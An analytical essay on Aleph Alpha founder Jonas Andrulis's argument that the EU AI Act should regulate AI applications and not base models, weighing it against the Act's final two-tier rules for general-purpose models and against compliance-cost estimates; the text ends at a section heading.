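# Jonas Andrulis on regulating AI applications instead of base models

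## Andrulis, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act's two kinds of rules

Jonas Andrulis is a German engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 and led it until October 2025. In those years the European Union negotiated and adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. In the German debate on the drafts, Andrulis argued that the law should govern risky uses of AI, and that heavy duties on the companies that train the underlying models would favour rich US firms over European start-ups.

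Both arguments depend on the difference between a base model and an application. A base model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can build many products on. An application is a product or process that uses a model for a particular purpose, such as screening job candidates. The Act has rules for both, and the rules for base models came late, after much dispute.

### Andrulis and Aleph Alpha

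Andrulis studied industrial engineering at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wrote a thesis on Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain events depend on one another) and worked as a consultant. He then founded two software companies, one for planning logistics and one for training and checking deep-learning systems with human involvement. After that he spent three years at Apple as an engineering manager for AI research, first in its Special Projects Group and later for the voice assistant Siri. This account comes from the biography in UnternehmerTUM's *Now we can't let ourselves be left behind* (2022), an interview on the Munich start-up centre's website.

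Aleph Alpha trained large language models and sold their use to companies and public authorities. *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) dates the release of its model Luminous to April 2022; the model could analyse and produce text and images in five languages. The company never intended to sell to consumers, and *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base* (Lüber, 2024) contrasts Luminous with ChatGPT on this point. The article also names comprehensible results as the company's core idea.

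The company courted politicians well before most of them had heard of language models. In 2021 its head of communications wrote *Aleph Alpha und Künstliche Intelligenz „Made in Europe“* (Lehmhaus, 2021) for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats. The paper warned that if Germany merely bought AI from the US or China, it would lose its say in how the technology developed. It argued that Europe needed its own models, built on all its languages and on the EU's values. It also described a demonstration system that helped officials answer parliamentary questions, for instance by showing which other departments had to contribute.

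Andrulis used nearly the same phrases in the UnternehmerTUM interview a year later, including the comparison with a "Sputnik moment", so his own views and the company's lines are hard to tell apart at this stage. One passage sounds more like him, where he said that US companies adjust AI to the values that prevail in the US and that, although he often agreed with those values, he wanted "the option to act myself". He was also concerned that Europe would give up much of the economic value AI created if it remained a customer.

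This message became attractive after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Bergen, Andrulis was soon meeting Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently and appearing with the economy minister, Robert Habeck, to promote "AI made in Europe". The opposition Christian Democrats' group proposed him as an expert for the German parliament's digital affairs committee hearing on generative AI in May 2023, according to the Bundestag (2023) witness list.

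Few other companies could have been presented as Germany's answer to OpenAI. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis's written evidence for that hearing, called Aleph Alpha the only company in Europe that offered base models comparable in size to those of the American leaders. He had an obvious interest in describing it that way, and the description was soon out of date. By the end of 2023 the Paris company Mistral had raised a large sum to build its own base models. Ludwig Ensthaler, Aleph Alpha's first investor, told Bergen that the company drew attention because Germany suddenly cared about AI and the attention "needed a target". When the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* put Andrulis on its cover and told all of Europe to hope for his success, Ensthaler wondered whether it was a joke. The idea of a German answer to OpenAI therefore probably owed at least as much to politicians'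 wish for one as to the abilities of Luminous.

The company gave up that contest in 2024. It kept developing models, but its main product became PhariaAI, software that companies and authorities use to run AI tools on models from Aleph Alpha or its rivals. heise's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* reported Andrulis's departure as chief executive in October 2025, as influence grew for the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns the Lidl supermarkets and one of Aleph Alpha's largest shareholders. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha’s former CEO lures Apple engineer from US* (2026) describes CNTR, the start-up he has since founded for AI systems that work together with people in industry. Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement with the Canadian company Cohere in September 2026. The merged company will carry Cohere's name, according to Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026).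 In 2023, though, Andrulis was speaking as the head of a company that trained base models, and any duties on their developers would have applied to his company.

### Base models and applications

When a health insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their cover, at least two companies, and often three, are involved in providing it.

An AI company has trained a base model on a very large body of text and sells access to it. This company is the developer, which the Act calls the "provider" of the model. A software company buys access, connects the model to the insurer's policy documents, instructs it to answer only insurance questions, tests the result and sells it as a chatbot under its own brand. The Act calls the software company a "downstream provider" because it built the application. The insurer puts the chatbot on its website and is the deployer, the organisation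 that uses an AI system in its own work.

A company's roles depend on what it does, so one company can hold several. If the insurer's own staff build the chatbot on a purchased model, the insurer is both the builder and the deployer. It is also both if it hires a contractor but launches the chatbot under its own name, because the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider to include anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name or trademark. In neither case is the insurer the developer of the base model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that even a company that fine-tunes a purchased model, by training it further on its own data, does not automatically take on the developer's duties.

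Aleph Alpha itself both developed models and built applications. In July 2024 it announced that government employees in its home state of Baden-Württemberg would soon use its software to search documents and write emails. Bergen reported that one part of the system ran on Aleph Alpha's own model and another on a model from Mistral. Aleph Alpha built the application for both parts, but for the second it used a model that someone else had trained, like the software company in the insurer example.

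Knowledge is spread unevenly along such a chain. The AI company knows what data it trained the model on and how the model did in tests, but it may never learn that an insurer is using it. The insurer knows its customers but nothing about the training data. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who spoke directly after Andrulis at the 2023 hearing, told the committee that normally no single actor has all the information needed to comply with the Act. He asked for rights to information that would connect all the actors, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023). A legislator who wants somebody to be responsible for the chatbot therefore has to decide which duties go to which company, and the EU's institutions gave three different answers between 2021 and 2024.

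### Three legal designs

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. According to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, it banned uses with unacceptable risks, set strict rules for high-risk uses, and set transparency rules for certain low-risk uses. Screening job candidates was a high-risk use. The Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of all applications. It had borrowed the structure from EU product safety law, which places the main duties on the manufacturer of the finished product. Under the proposal, those duties fell on the company that put the finished AI system on the market.

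Developers of base models had little role in this design. A recital, part of a law's explanatory preamble, mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties who should cooperate with the makers and users of AI systems. In the insurer example, the AI company would have had to do little more than help the software company when asked. According to Kutterer, this was because the Commission was thinking of narrow models, trained for one task such as classifying images, and assumed that whoever built a high-risk system would get the necessary information from its suppliers.

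A model that can do almost anything is hard to place in a scheme that sorts AI by purpose. The member states' governments, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, worked on this problem through 2022 and agreed on a partial solution on 6 December, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Their text extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI and left the details to a later legal act. The rules still depended on use, so, as Kutterer points out, a developer could escape them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

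The European Parliament took longer and so could react. The text it adopted on 14 June 2023 kept the rules for uses and added Article 28b, which put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", as base models were then called. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test and document their models, and meet several other requirements, regardless of how customers later used the models. The article had no size threshold and no general exception for open-source models. Andrulis wrote his evidence in May 2023, just after the responsible parliamentary committees had approved this draft, and he quoted Article 28b at length to object to it.

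After hard negotiations at the end of 2023, the EU adopted the Act in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, with the rules for uses still in it. A company that offers a customer chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Using AI to assess risk and set prices for an individual's health insurance is a high-risk use, which brings strict duties for both the insurer and the company that built the system. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties but kept this structure, as AI Act Documents' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

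In place of Article 28b the Act has a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models", its name for base models, with two tiers of duties. The lower tier applies to every developer that offers such a model on the EU market. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including how the developer trained and tested it, and to give it to the authorities on request;
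- to give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the means to recognise when rights holders have reserved their rights;
- to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

The information duty addresses the problem Hacker described. It gives the software company in the insurer example a right to know what it is building on, while protecting the developer's trade secrets. Developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and those who do not must show compliance by other adequate means.

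Developers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation and information duties, but the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for everyone. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model under its licence, and publish its parameters, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), along with information on its architecture and use. Open source code, which Lehmhaus advertised as a virtue of Aleph Alpha, would not be enough on its own.

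These duties are lighter than Parliament had wanted. Article 53 requires an ordinary developer to describe its model and account for its data, but not to look for dangers to health, fundamental rights or democracy. That obligation has moved to the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable base models may cause whatever people use them for. AI Act Documents' *Article 55* also requires developers of these models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

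Which models belong in this tier depends on their capabilities, and capabilities are hard to measure. Article 51 therefore uses computation as a stand-in. As the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's edition of these articles, has it, a model counts as having "high impact capabilities" when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at six operations for each parameter and each token (word fragment) of training text:

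training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, 60 percent of the threshold.

The number creates only a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model, because of its particular characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below it in the upper tier, and may consider the model's reach; Kutterer mentions 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one marker. The number is in some tension with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with the most advanced ones. That standard rises as the best models improve, but 10²⁵ stays the same until the Commission changes it. As training runs grow, more and more models far from the frontier will exceed it.

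In the case of the insurer's chatbot, the upper tier makes no difference to the insurer or the software company, but it matters a good deal to the AI company that trained the model. If the model is above the threshold and the presumption stands, that company owes all the Article 55 duties, even if no customer uses the model for anything riskier than answering questions about dental cover.

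## The argument that risk lies in the use of a model

Andrulis had argued in May 2023 against duties of this kind, which apply to a model regardless of what customers do with it. He made the point most carefully in a short passage of his written evidence to the Bundestag's digital committee. In question 14, the committee had asked what developers of base models should have to tell companies further down the supply chain, and at what point the high-risk rules should start to cover applications of generative AI.

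Andrulis conceded that deep-learning models are unpredictable to some degree, as people are, but wrote that companies using them in high-risk areas must be able to meet their responsibility. For that they need transparency about the supplier's methods and the ability to understand and shape the environment in which the model runs. If nobody can trace how an important function arrives at its results, or if the customer cannot run it reliably on its own infrastructure, one can hardly expect responsible and safe use. He argued that any regulation of base models had to aim for such use. Data protection, copyright and climate protection were also important, but they belonged in other laws. He did not answer the question about the starting point of the high-risk rules.

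This position still depends on developers disclosing their methods, since customers cannot otherwise learn them, so it is narrower than a call for no rules on models. Yet in his previous answer, Andrulis had attacked Article 28b's duty to supply extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions as one of several duties that a small company could hardly fulfil. The two answers do not fit together well. He may have wanted disclosure to come from contracts, with legally responsible deployers refusing to buy from secretive suppliers, but he did not write that.

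His wishes also look rather like a list of Aleph Alpha's products. According to the Bundestag record, he complained at the hearing that US suppliers were forcing customers into cloud services and no longer revealed even the size of their models. He added that Aleph Alpha was the first company to let users trace where the content of an answer came from. He also remarked that the draft did not yet require independence from a supplier, an odd point from someone who asked the same committee to keep regulation as low as possible. The demand is still reasonable. In *The quest for sovereignty* (2023), an interview for the German IT company msg, he gave the example of the financial sector, where somebody must be able to audit a result and only a human being can take responsibility for it.

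At the hearing, Andrulis told the committee that parts of the draft read as if every computer maker had to prevent people from writing nasty letters on its machines, and had to account for its efforts. He said the EU was regulating "Basistechnologie" (basic technology), and that a developer like Aleph Alpha could neither foresee nor control what its customers did with it. Later in the session he asked how far a maker of computers or electricity could answer for how people used them. This comparison is the nearest thing found to an outright statement that the law should regulate uses and leave the technology alone. Web searches for interviews in *Handelsblatt*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and heise turned up none in which he says so directly.

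In the msg interview, Andrulis made the comparison differently, likening the draft to a demand, made when computers were new, to "regulate every use" of them. Taken literally, he was objecting to rules for uses, which his own argument recommends. The remark may have been loose, but it suggests that he cared at least as much about having less regulation as about having it in the right place.

### The argument in steps

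Others in the industry put the case more bluntly. Rasmus Rothe, who chaired the German AI Association, told the committee that he had written a birthday card with a model, and that the same model could be used to spread fake news before an election. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." Mensch gave the example of C, a general-purpose programming language. Criminals write malware in C, and the response is to ban malware and strengthen networks, not to regulate the language. He considered a language model only a more abstract way of programming a computer, so he saw nothing in its behaviour that called for a different approach.

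None of them set the argument out in full, but it seems to run like this:

1. A base model harms no one until somebody uses it.
2. The same model serves harmless uses and dangerous ones.
3. Which safeguards make sense depends on the use.
4. So the law should attach its duties to the application, and to the companies that build and deploy it.

How far this conclusion relieves developers of responsibility depends on who draws it. Mensch spoke for a developer, whereas many of the more than 400 members of Rothe's association built products on other companies' models or used such products. In its statement of 30 November 2023, a week before the final negotiations, the German AI Association (2023) asked the negotiators to keep the Act focused on specific high-risk applications rather than on models. It also insisted that developers give their customers enough documentation to meet their duties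 and manage their liability.

The association argued that a deployer that does not know what a model can and cannot do has to buy expensive safeguards, if it can afford them, and still runs a legal risk it cannot judge. Many such companies would then avoid the technology, and European developers would lose customers. The association therefore supported giving developers duties towards the companies that build on their models, and wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, also looked for a middle way that would neither release developers from all responsibility nor overregulate the start of the value chain.

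The German business groups that had to consider both buyers and sellers accepted the use-based argument as a reason to put most duties on applications, but not as a reason to exempt developers from all duties.

### Before anybody uses the model

The first premise is true in the sense that a trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing while it stays on a disk. But to train it, the developer has already copied texts, processed personal data and used a lot of electricity. Any harm this causes to authors, the people in the data or the climate is done before the first customer signs a contract.

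Andrulis answers this by asking lawmakers to keep copyright, data protection and climate out of the AI Act. His answer is fair, because an author whose work somebody copies without permission needs the same protection whether or not the copy ends up in a training set. The German AI Association took the same position on copyright and pointed to the EU directive of 2019. But with this answer Andrulis concedes that developers have duties before anyone uses a model, and disputes only which law should contain them.

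A developer can also use a model in its own research or software development without selling it. A defender of the use-based view can reply that the developer is then its own deployer, and that a law on uses could list this use like any other. That works in principle, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include it, and a legislator who wanted to add it would need to know how developers use their models internally, which brings back some duty on developers to report.

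Misuse by outsiders is harder to fit into this argument. At a press briefing on 7 December 2023, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), Philipp Hacker, who had testified alongside Andrulis in May, argued that the most capable models are better than weaker ones at generating genetic sequences for new viruses or certain chemicals. He added that people can quickly and cheaply strip the built-in safeguards from a model they can download. Someone who does this builds no product and does not intend to obey a law on applications. Mensch's remedy, to ban the harmful product and strengthen the defences, is plausible for malware, because a company can repair its network after an attack, but it is much less reassuring for a virus. Theft is also hard to fit into the argument, because only the developer can keep a thief from copying the model, which is why the Act's cybersecurity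 duty for the most capable models falls on developers.

By the autumn of 2023 Aleph Alpha had itself accepted that one can look for danger in a model before anyone builds on it. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) is a joint statement by that association of AI businesses and three companies, Aleph Alpha among them. It gives the company's position and contains no words from Andrulis personally. The signatories objected to the tiers then under discussion because these departed from the "use case-specific concept" of the Act, and they denied that the amount of computation used in training had any bearing on a model's risk. But they granted that very capable models can pose increased risks, and proposed a list of duties for every base model:

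- to document the training data, the known risks, the results of evaluations and the environmental impact;
- to carry out internal red-teaming, which is adversarial testing by the developer's own staff;
- to cooperate with the supervising authority and disclose information when it raises an alert.

Developers who did not publish their model and its risk documentation would also have had to let outsiders test the model before release and independent auditors examine it afterwards. This goes well beyond what Andrulis had asked for in May, and the environmental item contradicts him, since he had wanted climate protection left to other laws. The company was bargaining by then, and the signatories offered their list as a "possible middle ground", so it may show what Aleph Alpha could accept rather than what it wanted. Even so, a company that considers a model harmless until it is put to use has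 no reason to offer to have it tested before then.

### One flaw in many products

Nobody in the debate denied that one model can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes, but they disagreed about what follows from this. Andrulis concluded that a developer cannot answer for uses it cannot foresee. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford who also testified in May, argued at the December briefing that a technology with so many uses that nobody can estimate the risks is high-risk by definition.

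Wachter made her own comparison, with pottery. Whoever supplies the clay must make sure that it is not poisonous. The potter decides whether to make a vase or an ashtray, and is responsible for that choice. The buyer can put flowers in the vase or hit somebody over the head with it. Each of the three has duties for what they control. In December she added that if a mountain spring were contaminated with lead, it would be strange to force every household to install a filter and leave the spring as it was. Hacker agreed that it makes no sense to correct the same error a thousand times in applications instead of once in the base model.

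Jascha Bareis made the same objection in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), a polemic published the day before the final negotiations began. Bareis argued that security gaps and discriminatory biases in one model can spread into many applications, and that without duties on developers, the cost of dealing with them moves to thousands of public agencies and smaller companies. The article gives no example of a flaw spreading this way, so it supports the claim that flaws can spread but provides little evidence of how often they do.

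Computers and clay are such different comparisons because they contribute different amounts to the result. A computer adds nothing to the content of a nasty letter, but a base model writes the letter, and what it writes depends on how the developer trained it. Mensch's example has the same weakness. A C program does what a programmer wrote, and another programmer can read it, whereas a language model supplies content that the application's builder neither wrote nor chose. The law also regulates makers of general-purpose goods when the good itself is at fault. In the EU, for example, a computer maker is responsible if its machine gives the owner an electric shock, regardless of how the owner was using it.

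A good reply to Wachter's spring analogy is that many flaws of a language model matter only in some uses, whereas lead is poisonous in every household. Catelijne Muller, president of the AI policy organisation ALLAI, told the committee that a model that tends to make things up is unsuitable for medical diagnosis, and that one with biases is unsuitable for recruitment. She was arguing that developers could hardly call such risks unforeseeable, because OpenAI itself had described these flaws in GPT-4. But her first example also supports Andrulis, because the same tendency to make things up is a minor nuisance, or even an advantage, for somebody writing a novel.

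This suggests a division of labour in which the developer, because it has the model, looks for flaws and tells its customers about them, and the builder of the application, because it knows the purpose, judges whether they matter. Requiring the developer to remove every flaw would go too far and would force it to guess at uses, as Andrulis complained. The developer can find and disclose flaws without guessing what a particular customer will do.

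### Safeguards and the limits of a purchased model

The best part of the argument is its premise that safeguards depend on how a model is used, and in May 2023 even its later critics accepted most of it. Hacker told the committee that rules at the level of the model should be the exception, apart from certain minimum standards. He argued that risk management belonged at the level of the application, since nobody can tell in advance which of a million possible uses will come about. Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, agreed. By December Hacker wanted more from developers, including cybersecurity and technical measures to reduce misuse, but he still held that context mattered.

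However, the builder of an application often has to choose safeguards for a model it cannot examine. It usually reaches the model over the internet, sending text and getting text back. Wachter compared testing a model this way to inspecting a house by questioning the doorman. The builder can give the model instructions, filter its answers, have a person check them or perhaps train the model further on its own examples. But it can't look up what the developer put into the model or reliably remove it.

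A company that builds on another developer's model may not be able to count on having the same model next month. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, asked the committee whether developers should be free to withdraw a service without notice when whole companies may depend on it. She also asked whether it was fair for developers to use their terms of use to make customers solely responsible for accurate and lawful output.

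Andrulis wanted customers to be able to run the model on their own servers. A customer that does so can keep one version for as long as it likes and record everything the model does, which solves Helberger's problem of the service that disappears. This helps less with inspection, because a customer that has a copy of the model still sees only billions of numbers and needs the developer to explain how they came about.

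The other possible answer, that customers can negotiate for the information they need, probably holds for a large bank. A software company with twenty employees is in a weaker position, and it already has trouble with the rules on uses of AI. Drawing on interviews with organisations, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that small and medium-sized companies often find it hard to work out which rules apply to a particular use. The Act overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, and companies must show that they comply with all of them. A law that regulated only applications would leave all the compliance work to these companies.

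### The insurer's two systems

The health insurer's chatbot is an easy case, because the Act's rules for uses require little beyond telling customers that it is a machine.

Suppose the insurer now asks the software company for a second system, which reads applications for health insurance and proposes a price. The base model is the same, but this is a high-risk use, so once the high-risk duties apply, the software company must manage the system's risks, test it and document it. If the insurer's own staff used the chatbot for this purpose without asking anybody, Article 25 would put the builder's duties on the insurer. The longer study of the same title from the Bertelsmann Stiftung treats this article, with its rules on modified models and on cooperation between companies, as part of the regulation of the value chain. The use-based approach works here as its defenders promise, because the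 legal duties change with the purpose even though the model stays the same.

Suppose also that the model has picked up from its training texts a connection between certain surnames and poor health. The software company can discover this by submitting a few hundred applications twice each, with different surnames, and comparing the prices. If the prices differ, it can remove the surnames before the text reaches the model. But an address or a turn of phrase may carry the same information, and the software company does not know what other connections to test for. The AI company might know, from its training data or its own tests.

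The table compares two laws. Both have the Act's rules for high-risk uses, but one has no duties for developers, while the other adds the Act's chapter on base models.

| | Rules for uses only | Rules for both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the prices for accuracy and bias | Software company | Software company |
| Supervising the system in daily use | Insurer | Insurer |
| Recording how the model was trained and tested | Nobody | AI company |
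| Telling the builder about the model's capabilities and limits | AI company, if the contract says so | AI company, by law |
| Looking for dangers in the model itself | Nobody | AI company, but only if the model counts as a systemic risk |
| Repairing the model | AI company, if it chooses | AI company, if it chooses, unless the flaw is part of a systemic risk |

Under both laws, the software company is rightly responsible for the pricing test, because only it knows that the model is setting prices. With rules for both layers, it can learn what kind of data went into the model and what limits the AI company knows of, and choose its tests accordingly.

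The insurer does not get a less biased model, because the final Act does little about bias at the source, Wachter's spring, in models below the systemic-risk tier. The company that makes such a model need not look for a bias about surnames, and if it never looked, it has nothing to pass on. Article 28b would have required it to look, since bias is a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights, and to reduce any bias it found. Reducing the bias in the model itself would also have helped every other insurer that used it.

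The information the software company gains is also close to what Andrulis had asked for in question 14, when he wrote that companies in high-risk areas need to know their supplier's methods. His argument about use gives him no good reason to oppose the developer's duty to provide that information. If he had a good reason, it was what the duties would cost a company the size of Aleph Alpha.

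## The argument that duties on developers favour US companies

Andrulis had made his case about cost in his previous answer, to question 13. The committee noted that almost three quarters of all large base models came from the US and another 15 percent from China, and asked how Germany and Europe could avoid becoming mere buyers. Andrulis replied that Aleph Alpha had so far raised 28 million euros, roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's capital. He wrote that Europe's only chance was to put the technology to use quickly, and that the EU's plans were making that harder.

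Part of his complaint was that the law was uncertain. The draft kept changing, used many vague legal terms and deliberately left details to standards bodies and authorities, so it might take years for the European Court of Justice to settle what the law meant. Customers were already anticipating the rules in contract negotiations, which created work for the company long before any duty applied. He added that regulation put off founders and investors, and took up the time of experts who should have been looking for new business models.

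Andrulis said it was therefore no surprise that very well-funded companies from outside Europe were calling for strong regulation. With their "Heerscharen von Juristen" (armies of lawyers), they could meet the state's demands for documentation, transparency and risk assessment, and fight over them in court if necessary, but start-ups and small companies could not. He named no company, but he may have been thinking of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked the US Senate eight days before the hearing to require licences for the most capable models.

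Andrulis claimed that the duties burden small developers more and that large US companies want them for this reason. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, since a company may gain an advantage over its rivals from a law it would rather not have.

### The duties he attacked

Andrulis quoted four duties from Article 28b:

- to identify and reduce the harm a model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, for example with the help of independent experts, and to document the risks that remain;
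- to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training;
- to give the model appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how well people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity over its whole life, and to check them through extensive testing and outside experts.

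He asked how a small company was supposed to fulfil the first of these duties, since it would need to hire people who knew about constitutional law, environmental protection, and health and safety, at a cost nobody could foresee. He thought this would also make it risky to use any open-source base model. He wrote that similar considerations applied to the other three, but he did not go through them.

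The objection is convincing for the first and last duties, which were open-ended. Nobody could say in 2023 what an "appropriate" level of interpretability was for a large language model, and no technical standards existed for the article. A large developer would have had the same difficulty but could have afforded a long argument with the authorities. Documentation is a more ordinary task, and Andrulis's own customers needed some of it. He did not mention the duty to set up a quality management system, although it may have been one of the most expensive.

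### One million euros

Andrulis gave no estimate of what compliance would cost. His argument works with any sum, as long as the cost is about the same for a small developer as for a large one:

burden = cost of compliance ÷ funds of the developer

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every developer one million euros. A company with 28 million euros would spend 3.6 percent of its money on compliance, while a company with 28 billion euros would spend 0.0036 percent.

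The figure of 28 million was right at the time. *Aleph Alpha*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia article, lists 5.3 million euros raised in 2020 and 23 million in 2021. But the figure was out of date within six months, because in November 2023 Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it had raised more than 500 million US dollars from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group. The company disclosed in the press release that the total included research funding and licences that investors had bought in advance, but most of the coverage was about the half billion.

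In July 2024 the business magazine *Capital* reported that much less had arrived. Internal documents showed that investors had paid in less than 110 million euros, according to a translation of the article, Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*. Aleph Alpha had asked for only 100 million dollars in a presentation for the same round. Earlier that year Andrulis had told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* that the money would "flow completely". The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024) reports that the company then gave its own breakdown of 110 million euros in equity, 300 million in research funding and 60 million in order commitments. The research money went to Aleph Alpha Research, which belongs to a non-profit foundation, and Bergen describes it as a ten-year grant.

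The illustrative million looks very different depending on which of these sums one chooses:

| Funds | Amount in euros | One million euros as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by May 2023 | 28 million | 3.6% |
| Equity from the round of November 2023 | 110 million | 0.9% |
| Whole package announced in November 2023 | 470 million | 0.2% |
| A company with a thousand times the funds of May 2023 | 28 billion | 0.0036% |

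Equity is the best basis for comparison, because a company can spend it on whatever it needs, including lawyers. Aleph Alpha's group accounts, the *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, also support the lower figure. They show a capital reserve of 138.5 million euros at the end of 2024. This reserve is essentially what shareholders have paid in beyond the nominal value of their shares, and it almost exactly equals the old 28 million plus the new 110 million.

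The new money cut the burden to about a quarter of its earlier level, or less counting the earlier equity, but left Aleph Alpha far behind OpenAI. The difference comes from size, not nationality, since a small American developer selling in Europe would have had the same problem as a small German one. The same million would have been 0.26 percent of the 385 million euros that Mistral raised a month later.

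Comparing the cost with funding may understate the problem for a young company. Aleph Alpha's sales in 2023 were just under one million euros, according to Bergen, so the illustrative cost of one million euros would have used up the whole year's revenue. By 2025 the group's revenue had risen to 41.5 million euros, and the same cost would have been 2.4 percent of it.

### An estimate for Article 28b

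The Future Society, a non-profit, estimated the cost of compliance in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023). The analysis assumes that each model needs five additional full-time staff to test it for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and a flat 360,000 euros for documentation and quality management. It compares these costs with the total investment in the model, including chips, energy and a year's salaries. The costs in euros below are sums of the analysis's cost components.

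| Computation used in training (operations) | Investment in the model | Cost of Article 28b | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 61 million euros | 0.82 million euros | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | 234 million euros | 0.98 million euros | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | 1,993 million euros | 1.41 million euros | 0.07% |

The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible and recommended stricter rules than those then under negotiation. But the figures also confirm the mechanism Andrulis describes. The largest developer in the table invests 33 times as much as the smallest, but its compliance cost is only about 70 percent higher. As a share of investment, the smallest developer's compliance cost is therefore almost twenty times that of the largest.

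For a company like Aleph Alpha, the share would have been higher still. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends 41 million euros a year on staff, a figure it derived from OpenAI's expenses. Aleph Alpha's accounts show personnel costs of 13 million euros for 2024, and using that number in the first row raises the share to about 2.5 percent. The analysis also leaves out the cost of the copyright summary that Andrulis attacked. On the other hand, it uses San Francisco salaries, which it says are usually two or three times those in the EU.

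The organisation called these calculations back-of-the-envelope, and they rest partly on interviews and on costs in other industries. They still suggest that Article 28b would have added a few percent to a small developer's cost for a model. That burden is unwelcome and unequal, but it seems unlikely to decide a contest in which one side has hundreds of times as much money. The estimate leaves out the cost of the uncertainty Andrulis described, such as a customer hesitating to sign, which may have mattered more than the testing for a company with so little revenue.

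### What the large companies asked for

His claim about motives fits the documents less well. In October 2023 Google sent EU policymakers a paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, that made much the same request as his. Google wanted the rules for general-purpose AI "confined to systems deployed (or serving as components) in high-risk applications", and a code of practice for the most advanced models. It rejected thresholds based on computation, arguing that two models trained with the same amount could differ greatly in safety, and preferred performance tests, like crash tests for cars.

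Google also called compulsory outside testing of every model disproportionate, because standards and qualified testers were lacking and because testers might learn trade secrets. Aleph Alpha had accepted some outside testing in a joint statement it signed that autumn. Google was therefore asking for less regulation of models than Aleph Alpha, even though its many lawyers were supposed to give it an advantage over small competitors under such rules.

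*Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials to soften the draft Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation around the world. In a 2022 paper, the company had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Andrulis was right that large US companies called for regulation, but Google and OpenAI tried to reduce their own duties under this law.

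His claim about the difference in resources was better supported. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the company's entry in the official German register, puts its 2023 lobbying spending at 30,001 to 40,000 euros. The later entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 50,001 to 60,000 euros and half a full-time post for 2025. These sums cover only contacts with the German parliament and government, and exclude compliance lawyers. Even so, Andrulis's direct access to the chancellor was probably worth more to the company than its lobbying budget.

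In 2026 Americans had a similar argument about their own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks and admit outside testers. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and the government could block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Andrulis had suspected the same of the companies calling for rules in 2023.

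Sacks had a stronger case in one respect, because Amodei had asked for specific and binding duties. But these duties would apply to companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. A developer the size of Aleph Alpha in 2023 would face none of the costs that Andrulis feared, and the waiting period would even give slower competitors time to catch up. The suspicion is more plausible in the case of a newcomer that reaches the frontier with less money and then needs the government's permission to train its next model.

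### Rules for uses cost money too

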